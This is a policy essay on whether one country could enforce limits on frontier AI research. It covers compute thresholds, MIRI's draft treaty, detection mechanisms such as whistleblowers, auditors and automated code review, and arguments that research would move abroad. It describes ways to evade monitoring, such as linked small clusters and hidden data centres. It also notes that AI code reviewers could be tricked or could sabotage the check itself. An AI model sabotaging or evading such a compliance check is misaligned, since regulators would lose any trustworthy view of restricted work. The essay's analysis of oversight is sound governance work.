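# Could a state regulate AI research within its borders? Surveillance capacity, hidden projects and the limits of secret programmes

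## What it would mean to regulate AI research within one country

Regulating AI research means using the law to limit work that makes AI systems more capable, whereas more familiar rules limit how people use existing systems. For more than a decade, writers on the long-term risks of AI have asked whether a government could do this within its own borders, and what its officials would have to be able to monitor.

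Regulating AI research within one country is a narrower problem than regulating it by treaty. A state can license, inspect, search and prosecute on its own territory, while abroad it can mostly only request cooperation. But those powers help only against work the authorities know about, and from outside, an AI lab can look like any other office where people work at computers.

### What goes into a model

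A more capable model comes from more compute, more or better data, or better algorithms. Compute means processing capacity, or the total number of calculations a job takes. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods a developer uses to structure the model, feed it data and correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, gives a growth rate for each. The compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of between two and six each year. This last trend, called algorithmic progress, causes much of the difficulty in drafting a law.

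Developers use compute for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to get answers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but companies need a great deal of capacity for inference, mainly because they have so many users.

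A researcher with an idea for a better method first tests it by training one small model with the change and another without it. If the change helps, she tries again at a larger scale, because practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small tests do badly in big ones. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the early tests need few chips and are hard for a regulator to notice, while checking an idea at scale takes far more hardware and makes the researcher easier to find. Although a single experiment may be small, research and development as a whole accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

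### Use, development and research

A law on use governs what a bank, a hospital or a trading firm may do with AI. Enforcing it is relatively ordinary work, since a customer or patient can usually complain, but it does not restrict research laboratories. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for preventing disasters from artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks), Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) noted that people were already calling for rules on automated trading. They doubted that regulating applications would carry over into regulating basic research.

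A law on AI development applies to the building of large models. It would naturally use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The regulator then has something fairly concrete to look for, because a training run happens in particular buildings over particular weeks and produces an electricity bill.

Research is harder to control because it produces knowledge, and a valuable new method may be a small piece of information that a person can remember and repeat. A state might still want to regulate it instead of only counting chips. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that controlling compute alone would let progress continue through data and algorithms. Suppose a law froze the compute that anyone could use for training, and methods kept improving by a factor of two to six a year. After three years, the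 same chips would do work that once took 8 to 216 times as many calculations. The true figure under a freeze would probably be lower, since researchers need compute to find better methods, and experts disagree about how long the trend can last. But even improvement at the bottom of that range would make a fixed compute threshold much less effective fairly quickly.

A ban on AI research would not necessarily close AI companies. In the kind of agreement Scher considers, firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research, meaning work that advances the most capable general-purpose models of the time, but could keep serving their existing models. The debate has not settled which research a ban should cover, and Scher leaves the boundary open, using "restricted research" for whatever a law or agreement forbids. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by Goertzel and Pitt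 that no clear line separates narrow AI from general AI, and that attempts to define one have failed. Even an inspector who could see everything in a laboratory would therefore have to judge whether the work was restricted. For example, a company that adjusts a model to cut its running costs might also find a way to train a stronger one.

### Whom the law would bind

How hard it is to enforce the rules depends heavily on who might break them. Scher distinguishes three groups: established AI developers, rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, and governments running secret projects.

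Established developers would be the easiest to regulate. They have addresses, employees and lawyers, and Scher describes them as generally law-abiding. Under a research law they would be declared organisations, meaning companies or laboratories that the regulator knows about and can monitor. Some already give outsiders a partial view of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

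Such disclosures are useful, but their value depends on what the company chooses to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before its second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which takes place in the second stage. A regulator who watched only pretraining loss would therefore miss whatever a company gained in that stage, even if the company was cooperating.

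With small or rogue groups, the difficulty comes earlier because the regulator does not know whom to inspect. Scher expects that if such researchers make any progress, it will either be slow and draw on contributions from many people, or come from a quite new approach to AI. That is reassuring about most groups, but a law could work against hundreds of hobbyists and still fail to stop a single team whose idea needed little hardware.

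The state's own agencies might also run hidden projects. Scher mainly considers a government hiding a project from its treaty partners, with secret data centres and very good security. Within one country, the government would have to enforce the law against itself. A civilian regulator might have no authority to enter a military site, or might not know that the site existed. Scher suggests that search warrants would probably have to be international, partly to avoid lax self-policing. A purely domestic law has no such remedy, so it may bind everyone except the ministry that most wants the technology. That might be enough for a state that wanted to keep dangerous work out of private hands, but not for one that wanted the work to stop.

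A covert project here means an AI development effort whose existence is hidden from those who enforce the rules. A handful of enthusiasts could run one, as could an intelligence service or a declared company that shows inspectors only its other work.

### How the question arose

Sotala and Yampolskiy first circulated their survey in 2013, when, by their account, mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. Much of their material on regulation concerns review boards. Yampolskiy had earlier co-proposed boards like those that oversee medical and social research at universities, which would examine AGI projects and impose anything from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. Another author, Wilson, proposed a treaty that would oblige states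 to regulate or suspend a line of research once a body of experts found reasonable concern about it.

A board can rule only on projects it knows about, so Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey next considers international mass surveillance. They wrote that global regulation requires both effective enforcement within a country and agreement among many countries on the rules. They cite Carl Shulman's suggestion that early AI systems could analyse data from wiretaps and wide-scale surveillance to check that nobody was building more advanced ones. They called large surveillance efforts ethically problematic and thought such efforts were unlikely to get political support at the time for the sake of AGI alone.

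Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the need for such measures depended on how easily someone could develop AGI in secret. Several of the writers they surveyed believed it would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, which needs substantial infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which less elaborate surveillance "might plausibly" detect. They offered no measurements to support this, and in 2013 there was little to measure. They also cautioned that rules may not work if researchers privately regard them as an annoyance and follow only their letter. On balance they supported regulation, though they were unsure what form it should take. They rejected giving up the technology altogether, and could find no lasting precedent for doing so with anything so general in its uses.

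In Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik argued that powerful militaries would not let private AI research continue indefinitely, and that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from whichever company had it. He allowed for exceptions if AI advanced too suddenly for anyone to see it coming, or if developers moved to a "safe haven" country, though he thought other states would probably put a stop to that, as they try to do with terrorism. Developers might also stay underground long enough to avoid being caught, but he expected this to become less likely as government surveillance improved. He gave that expectation only one sentence, with a pointer to Shulman's work, so it is better read as a hunch about a trend than as a finding.

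Tomasik also posted *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early argument about AI risk took place. One commenter objected that surveillance would have to stop the most powerful governments from secretly building something that might eventually need "nothing beyond a few programmers in a few rooms running code". Someone replied that this was a real issue and agreed that limits on AI would be much harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. The economist James Miller contributed fictional presidential briefings from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, the president has little hope of penetrating a Chinese programme that consists of only twenty software engineers. In another, American spies find the Chinese programme because it is large. These scenarios are not evidence, but they emphasise the size of the project, as later debate has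 done.

Thirteen years later, frontier AI research is not the work of a few programmers in a few rooms. The resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and one large data-centre campus can use as much electricity as about 830,000 homes, according to Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026). Sotala and Yampolskiy's guess about major investments has held up well, at least for work at the frontier. Tomasik's confiscations have not happened, and the leading developers are still private companies. But the commenter did write "eventually", and methods keep getting more efficient, so a fixed level of capability needs less hardware each year even while the frontier needs more.

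Secret projects may also come to need fewer programmers. Anthropic states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Scher expects that once they can do most of the research, a secret project will no longer need rare human experts, only compute. That would remove one way of finding it, since the project would recruit fewer people, and there would be fewer who could be interviewed or become informants.

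### Where the disagreement lies

There are three views on whether a state could enforce limits on AI research. The first is that it could, because advanced AI needs inputs too large and visible to hide. The second is that the research would escape any one state's law by moving abroad or by scaling down to run on hardware that nobody tracks. The third is that enforcement could work, but only if the state watched the whole population to find the few people doing restricted research.

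Much of the disagreement depends on five questions on which there is at least some evidence. First, surveillance has always been limited by the number of people available to watch, listen, read and judge. Does automated pattern recognition remove this labour limit? Second, what traces does a hidden project leave in power use, chip purchases, hiring or a sudden gap in someone's publications? Third, how did past secret programmes fare, and what problems did secrecy cause them? Fourth, how much AI research can people do on little hardware? Fifth, what did earlier legal controls on research achieve?

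## The case that a state could enforce limits on AI research

The most detailed case for enforcement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In June 2026 Scher, who works at MIRI, followed it with what he presented as early work on how governments could check that nobody was doing the forbidden research.

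Both documents concern governments that do not trust each other, but a single state could use much of what they propose. Under the draft, each country would have its own agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, punish violations, and give people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. A state could set up such an agency without a treaty, and its own officials could do what the draft assigns to American and Chinese inspectors, such as interviewing researchers and auditing companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, pointed out that many tools for checking a treaty would also work for domestic regulation. They had in mind opponents with the resources of a national government, so a state policing only private companies should find the job easier.

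A state acting alone cannot stop research elsewhere. Scher and colleagues guess that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This affects whether a domestic ban would be worthwhile, but not whether the state could enforce it.

### What the law would forbid

The draft's article on research would restrict work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the manufacture and design of AI chips. Officials would prohibit some of this work and let the rest continue under monitoring. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would also be illegal. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

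Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because algorithmic progress would otherwise continue until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

### Few people, large machines and a criminal ban

The argument starts from the small number of people who can advance the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors credited by six developers on recent models, ranging from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Because some leading companies, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count, Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. Probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. Broader groups are much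 larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences, around a million working for relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions knowing the basics. Scher and colleagues consider tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

The number determines what kind of policing is possible. An ordinary government agency could interview 5,000 people twice a year, but interviewing 10 million that often would be infeasible. Absences also stand out more in a small pool. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that even a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

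But the contributor lists count only people who do frontier work now, not those who could learn to. Barnett also thinks restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate their work. Scher thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems at least raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

Testing a method at scale takes large machines as well as skilled people, and machines are easier to count. The draft would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at peak performance.) It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would require official approval for runs above 10²². The chip limit follows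 from these thresholds. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

A group with enough money could try to avoid monitoring by linking many small clusters. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers describes a simulation by Robi Rahman in which linked sites, each too small to trigger monitoring, together passed 10²⁶ calculations on less than $4 billion of hardware. That price rules out rogue academics but not a government or a very large company, and passing a lower threshold would cost less. Rahman concludes that regulators would need to back up compute thresholds with chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

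The last step is deterrence. Scher expects most people and companies to obey a criminal ban, partly from fear of getting caught and partly because the work would become shameful. He also expects investors to withdraw as the legal and financial risks grow. He estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He gives no calculation for this figure, which he calls speculative and dependent on how credible the enforcement is. The estimate is for an international agreement, so for a single state it could apply only to research at home.

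Scher and colleagues assume that better methods normally cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. If the estimate were right, and on the crude assumption that progress slows in proportion to effort, researchers would need ten years to make one normal year's progress at 10 per cent of the old effort, and a century at 1 per cent. A compute threshold would then remain useful for much longer. But progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at once. And 1 to 10 per cent of 5,000 researchers is still 50 to 500 people, about the size of the group Scher and colleagues consider critical. The pace of progress would depend heavily on whether the people who carried on were the most capable ones,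 and on whether they could work together without getting caught.

A recent American bill suggests what penalties a single state might set. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, unveiled in September 2026 by Sanders and Casar, two progressive members of Congress, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare these with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

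Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill is also narrower than the draft treaty. The sponsors' summary covers developing and deploying AI systems but does not mention research into methods, so someone who found a more efficient way to train models on a small cluster might not be breaking the law.

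### The 28 mechanisms

Deterrence depends on a reasonable chance of detection, and most of Scher's paper describes 28 detection methods. He groups them by target and ranks them within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits. The last column of the table below describes how each group would work for a state acting alone.

| Target | Number | Examples | Use by a single state |
|---|---|---|---|
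| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Available within its borders, subject to its own courts |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance review of research plans, monitoring of chip design and fabrication | Mostly available, but many chip factories are abroad |
| Chip use | 5 | Checks for new training methods, screening of inference, limits on which models chips can run | Available for chips that the state has located |
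| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI that can do AI research, securing existing methods and data | Only partly effective, since models and methods can arrive from abroad |

Some of these measures would be ready almost immediately, while others, especially the checks on chip use, first need substantial technical research. Scher also includes a few measures that don't detect anything themselves, such as having leaders declare publicly that secret AI work is a serious offence even when a superior orders it.

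### Informants, interviews and searches

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the tools for finding covert projects, and MIRI considers protecting them an easy measure because it needs no new technology. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting financial misconduct, which lets informants stay anonymous, protects them legally from retaliation, and gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would protect suppliers and contractors as well as employees, extend protection to their families, and void any non-disclosure agreement that prevented reporting. The draft also relies on people reporting out of conscience, since those inside a secret project may be frightened of what they are building.

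A state could set this up alone, though it might have to fund the rewards differently. The financial programme funds its rewards from penalties on offenders who have money, but a covert AI group might have almost none. Whistleblowing works much better against large projects. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a project independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 100 members would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year, compared with about 10 per cent for a project with five.

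Officials could also interview people who used to do restricted research, or who now work close to it, and try to find out whether they had continued after the ban. The draft would have inspectors monitor these people's employment, and another version of the text, *Article IX*, adds their whereabouts. An expert who left a well-paid job and had no obvious new one would be a natural person to interview. People can lie in interviews, and Scher notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools, but he thinks even weak signals could give officials reason to investigate further.

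Investigators could then search homes, offices and computers for evidence. Researchers often leave a paper trail, because writing down ideas and results helps them with difficult work. A single state would have more freedom to search than treaty inspectors. The draft treaty allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, and every member of the treaty's governing council would have to agree to each one, while domestic courts have no such quota. But a judge will normally want some reason to suspect a particular person or place, so searches are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding an unknown project.

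### Inside the declared laboratories

The regulator knows where to find declared organisations but has to work out what their staff are doing. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in the riskiest ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, so there is good precedent for stationing officials permanently in a private business. It is less clear how much an AI auditor would notice, because a new training method may be a few lines in a very large body of code, and the auditor would have to recognise it as both new and forbidden.

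For this reason, Scher would have AI systems do most of the reading. An automated reviewer would screen all of a high-risk organisation's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and internal documents. It would report only what mattered for compliance, for example that a program contained a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not need to see the organisation's other secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs and security flaws.

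Using AI reviewers to enforce a law would be harder because the people under review might want the reviewer to fail. Inspectors would need to know that the reviewer had seen all the code every time, that it was competent, that nobody had tricked it into ignoring violations, and that it was not sabotaging the check itself. Even a perfect reviewer would miss work that employees did on their own devices. Scher proposes making high-risk researchers work in secured rooms without personal electronics, which would be a large change for people used to working from a laptop.

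### The check for unfamiliar methods

One of Scher's mechanisms uses declared chips to catch people whom the regulator does not know about. Anyone who wanted to train a model on a monitored cluster, or at least a model above a certain size, would have to submit the code. Inspectors, or more likely an automated reviewer, would check it for relevant methods that were not already known. The draft treaty has a similar rule, with a list of approved techniques for all training runs above 10²² calculations. An unlisted method in the code could be a sign that somebody had been doing restricted research.

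This check matters because a small hidden group would still want large machines. Suppose five researchers with a handful of chips find a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. The regulator may never notice their experiments. But to train a leading model with their method, they need far more chips than they own, and under the draft nearly all the large clusters are monitored. They would have to submit the code containing the method to train on one of those clusters, or else make do with their own chips. The regulator can therefore keep the discovery off the largest machines without finding where the group made it.

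The check cannot stop the group from making the discovery or passing it on, and it does nothing about training in a secret data centre. A single state could apply it only to clusters on its own territory. It would also cause some false alarms, since a company might improve a method without meaning to, and reviewers would have to decide how much someone can alter a familiar technique before it counts as new.

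### Unknown data centres and the risk of repression

Scher's main doubt concerns data centres hidden from the authorities. A group could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that come up with new ideas and write the code for experiments. If AI systems become good enough at research before a ban takes effect, a secret data centre alone would be enough to carry on the research, and interviews and whistleblowing would lose much of their value.

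A state looking for private data centres within its borders has some advantages over foreign inspectors. It can make owners report their chips, examine sales records, and question the technicians who build data centres. But Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Scher sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism about verifying research restrictions, and is uncertain overall how easy it would be.

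He also warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression, for suppressing legitimate research, or for watching people far more than the law requires. A confidential line for informants is not very intrusive, but a government that tracked scientists' jobs and monitored their computers could easily turn that system against its critics.

Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their draft are open to authoritarian abuse. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. It also supports a purely domestic ban less strongly, because one of the safeguards they suggest is shared control among several countries. A state acting alone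 could inspect laboratories without any other country's consent, but no other country would be in a position to object if it targeted the wrong people.

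## The case that research would escape any one state's law

A state can search any laboratory on its own territory, but researchers, money and ideas can move abroad. Sceptics of a national research law usually raise this problem first. They also doubt that a government would want to enforce the law while foreign rivals continued the research, that anyone could define the forbidden work, and that officials would have the skills to police it.

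### Research that moves abroad

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former US Under Secretary for Science now at the Hoover Institution, separates the use of AI from its development. He thinks governments can regulate how employers, lenders and police forces use AI, and notes that they already do. He thinks development is different because dozens of countries pursue it, researchers publish their methods, and anyone can buy compute, so no single jurisdiction can decide which capabilities exist.

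He illustrates this with banks. Some reformers want officials to supervise AI laboratories as examiners supervise banks, through continuous contact and confidential disclosure. That works for banks because they can't easily leave, since they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that found its supervisors intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source", and no later order could recall every copy of a model it had published.

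Koonin also thinks inspectors would find little. Nuclear programmes need large industrial plants, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but he sees no equivalent for AI. He writes that training a fairly large model on a rented cluster looks just like weather forecasting to an observer. That may be true for a foreign intelligence service, but this part of his argument is much weaker for a domestic regulator, which could order the cloud company to name its customer or require the customer to submit the training code.

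Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a narrower law, an American ban on new data centres, would not stop superintelligence. Companies could spend the money on better algorithms, run the improved models in existing data centres, or build new ones in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies would carry on regardless. To show how much algorithms can improve, Leahy and Alfour cite Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, who estimated that training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000, and that an equivalent model costs about $73 today. That is nearly a 600-fold fall, although some of it presumably comes from better chips.

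Leahy and Alfour reach the opposite conclusion to Koonin. They want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, built from agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. They would also welcome a single country banning superintelligence itself, but they oppose one country giving up "precursors" such as compute and current AI systems, which have military and economic uses. Their objection therefore counts against laws that restrict only hardware. A research law would at least restrict domestic work on better algorithms, though research could still move abroad and foreign competitors could continue theirs.

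The best reply is that a leading country's rules cover much of the field. The companies that Leahy and Alfour name as pursuing superintelligence are mostly American, so an American law would reach them, while the same law in a country with no frontier developer would achieve almost nothing. If a country does a share *s* of the world's frontier research, a ban cuts that research to a fraction *f* of its old level, and a fraction *m* of the lost work moves abroad, then world effort falls by roughly *s*(1 − *f*)(1 − *m*). With invented values of *s* = 60 per cent, *f* = 10 per cent and *m* = 25 per cent, the fall is about 40 per cent. For a country that does 5 per cent of the research, with *f* and *m* unchanged, it is about 3 per cent. If all the lost work moves abroad, world effort does not fall. The formula ignores the possibility that foreign laboratories would speed up in response.

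Nobody knows how much work would move. According to a note to *Article IX*, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. If a few dozen of them emigrated, another country would gain a large part of the world's experience in developing such models. Leahy and Alfour report that several former employees of American laboratories have already joined or co-founded Chinese companies. The emigrants would still need large data centres, which would limit where they could go.

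### Fear of a foreign rival

A government might be able to stop its own researchers and choose not to. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical paper on machines that design ever more intelligent machines, Chalmers (2010) describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the American military or government might try to prevent the creation of human-level or more intelligent AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built such AI first. This anecdote from a footnote is weak evidence of actual policy, but the reasoning is still common. Chalmers thought governments might well attempt prevention by legal, financial or military means, though he doubted they could succeed indefinitely.

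The law professor McGinnis (2010) made a similar argument in *Accelerating AI*. If the United States gave up AI, he wrote, rogue nations would have a greater incentive to develop it, so the only realistic alternative was a global agreement. He thought nobody could verify one, because there are many routes to advanced AI and, unlike work on a nuclear bomb, the "research can be done in a garage". He expected even a domestic ban to be hard to enforce, because the work was easy to do and the resulting inventions could be lucrative.

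McGinnis limited this last claim to "current levels of technology", and in 2010 a leading AI project did not need the huge data centre it needs now. His point about money has held up better, since the commercial rewards are now far larger.

The record of arms control gives the sceptics some support. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever inhibited a technological change that the United States both wanted to pursue and could pursue. This finding is less informative than it looks, since it leaves out the many agreements that governments sign because they have decided they don't want something.

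Koonin adds that restrictions would affect countries unequally. In a democracy with open research and independent courts, outsiders could see whether companies were complying, while in an authoritarian state compliance would effectively be optional. He concludes that slowing Western developers without equally slowing others is "strategic abdication".

This argument assumes that whoever builds the most advanced AI will control it. If so, coming second to a hostile state could be disastrous. Leahy and Alfour think that nobody would control a superintelligence, and that a system able to stage a coup would threaten the government of the country that built it. On that view, a country benefits from banning superintelligence at home whatever its rivals do, though a rival's superintelligence would still endanger it. So the disagreement is partly about what the technology would do, and better policing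 would not settle it.

Verification also looks more promising than it did in 2010. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes workable ways to check compliance with some international agreements. One would combine special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that could run computations without exposing secrets. The report is more pessimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing frontier development. If such tools worked, a government would have less reason to exempt its own laboratories out of fear.

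### Defining the forbidden research

A government willing to ban such research would still have to define what was illegal. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) asked how a state could ban research aimed at systems more generally capable than humanity, rather than slow all AI work. He had asked five to ten people, some of whom knew about policy, and none had thought about the question. His suggestions included making it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay somebody whose job description explicitly mentioned making one.

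A court would then have to decide what counts as AGI and what the accused was trying to do. Benson-Tilsen did not think this would necessarily make such a law unworkable, since murder law already depends on what a killer intended and believed. But he noted that a company could make the obvious excuse that it was building a "generalist scientist tool-AI", good at thinking but bad at acting on its own, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that this was a cover.

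Some campaigners would define the offence by its outcome and ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernández, a lawyer, objects in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) that such a rule cannot take effect until it is too late. The words "could lead to" might allow a court to act beforehand, but it would then have to settle a dispute between experts about the future in every case.

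Hernández wants measurable limits, like the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as a significant quantity. For AI she suggests, as illustrations, the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically. She would attach strict liability, making companies liable whatever their intent. She worries that legislators would otherwise choose compute limits because they are easy to measure, and that company lawyers would find ways around them, as multinationals do with tax law.

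A commenter who works in Tokyo replied that vague rules can work if officials enforce their spirit. In this person's experience, Japan's tax authority keeps its rules vague, publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions, and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. Hernández doubted that this would work in Europe without strict liability, and feared that companies would move their most dangerous projects offshore. Another commenter warned that precise rules can miss their purpose. The American ban on assault weapons, they said, dealt largely with how rifles looked and left more powerful hunting rifles legal.

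Suppose a university group looking for new antibiotics further trains a freely available language model to read chemistry papers, form hypotheses and plan experiments. Along the way, a student discovers how to do the reinforcement learning with a third of the usual compute. The whole project uses 10²¹ calculations, and nobody in the group is interested in AGI.

| What the law forbids | Would the project be legal? | Problem with the rule |
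|---|---|---|
| Work that could cause human extinction | Almost certainly | Experts would disagree about nearly every case |
| Trying to build AGI | Yes | A company with other aims could describe its work in the same way |
| Unapproved training above 10²² calculations | Yes | The student's method could make much larger runs cheaper |
| Models with specified dangerous abilities | Yes, if the model passes the tests | The tests apply to the model and not to the new method |
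| Better methods for creating frontier models | Probably not | It catches people who only wanted antibiotics |

The last rule follows MIRI's draft treaty, published on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. *Article VIII* covers gains in efficiency as well as capability. *Article II* defines the methods in question to include model designs, data curation and training algorithms, but excludes techniques such as prompting that leave the trained model unchanged. The student's discovery would be restricted if it also worked on frontier models, although the antibiotic research itself could continue. The definition would not cover her discovery if she had got the same saving by giving the model better instructions.

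Of the five rules, only this one directly covers the discovery that matters for AI progress, but it also covers a lot of routine engineering. Strict liability would make that worse because, as McGinnis pointed out, scientists find it hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI. The student might not know that she had done anything illegal.

A regulator could reduce this problem by answering questions before people start work, much as the Japanese tax authority does. It might approve the antibiotic project but order the group to keep the training method confidential. I think this is the most promising reply to the problem of definition, but it requires officials who understand AI research well enough to answer quickly and consistently.

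### What officials would be able to do

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (July 2026), Friedman doubts that fear alone would lead governments to acquire such abilities. He is criticising *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. The scenario moves from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in roughly three years. Its authors recommend the scenario rather than predict it, and their individual estimates of its probability range from 3 to 15 per cent.

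Friedman argues that state capacity is "specific to particular tasks". China is good at financing infrastructure, directing companies and allocating land and power, but poorly suited to independent auditing or truthful disclosure of military work. America has stronger legal institutions and more private technical expertise, but private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and agencies have overlapping powers. He complains that the scenario gives each country the strengths of both.

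A purely domestic law would avoid the bargaining between rivals that takes up much of Friedman's essay, but it would still need people able to enforce it. Prosecutors who handle ordinary corporate crime well may be unable to recognise a new training method. Outside evaluators could supply some of that knowledge, but Friedman points out that they would lack legal authority and procedures for settling disputes.

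The government would also have to withstand pressure to relax the rules. Koonin expects opposition from the many people who benefit from AI, including cancer doctors, farmers and software developers, and thinks no administration could maintain limits on development indefinitely. Hernández reports that acquaintances who helped draft the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI saw it repeatedly weakened after feedback from the companies expected to sign it.

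But governments can build capacity gradually, and Friedman himself supports investing in domestic regulation. He concedes that large data centres, advanced chip production and power infrastructure are easier to observe than ordinary software development. Koonin proposes that laboratories keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, though he warns that such requirements can turn into "compliance theater". Officials who had spent several years reading these records would be much better prepared to enforce a research law than an agency set up during a crisis.

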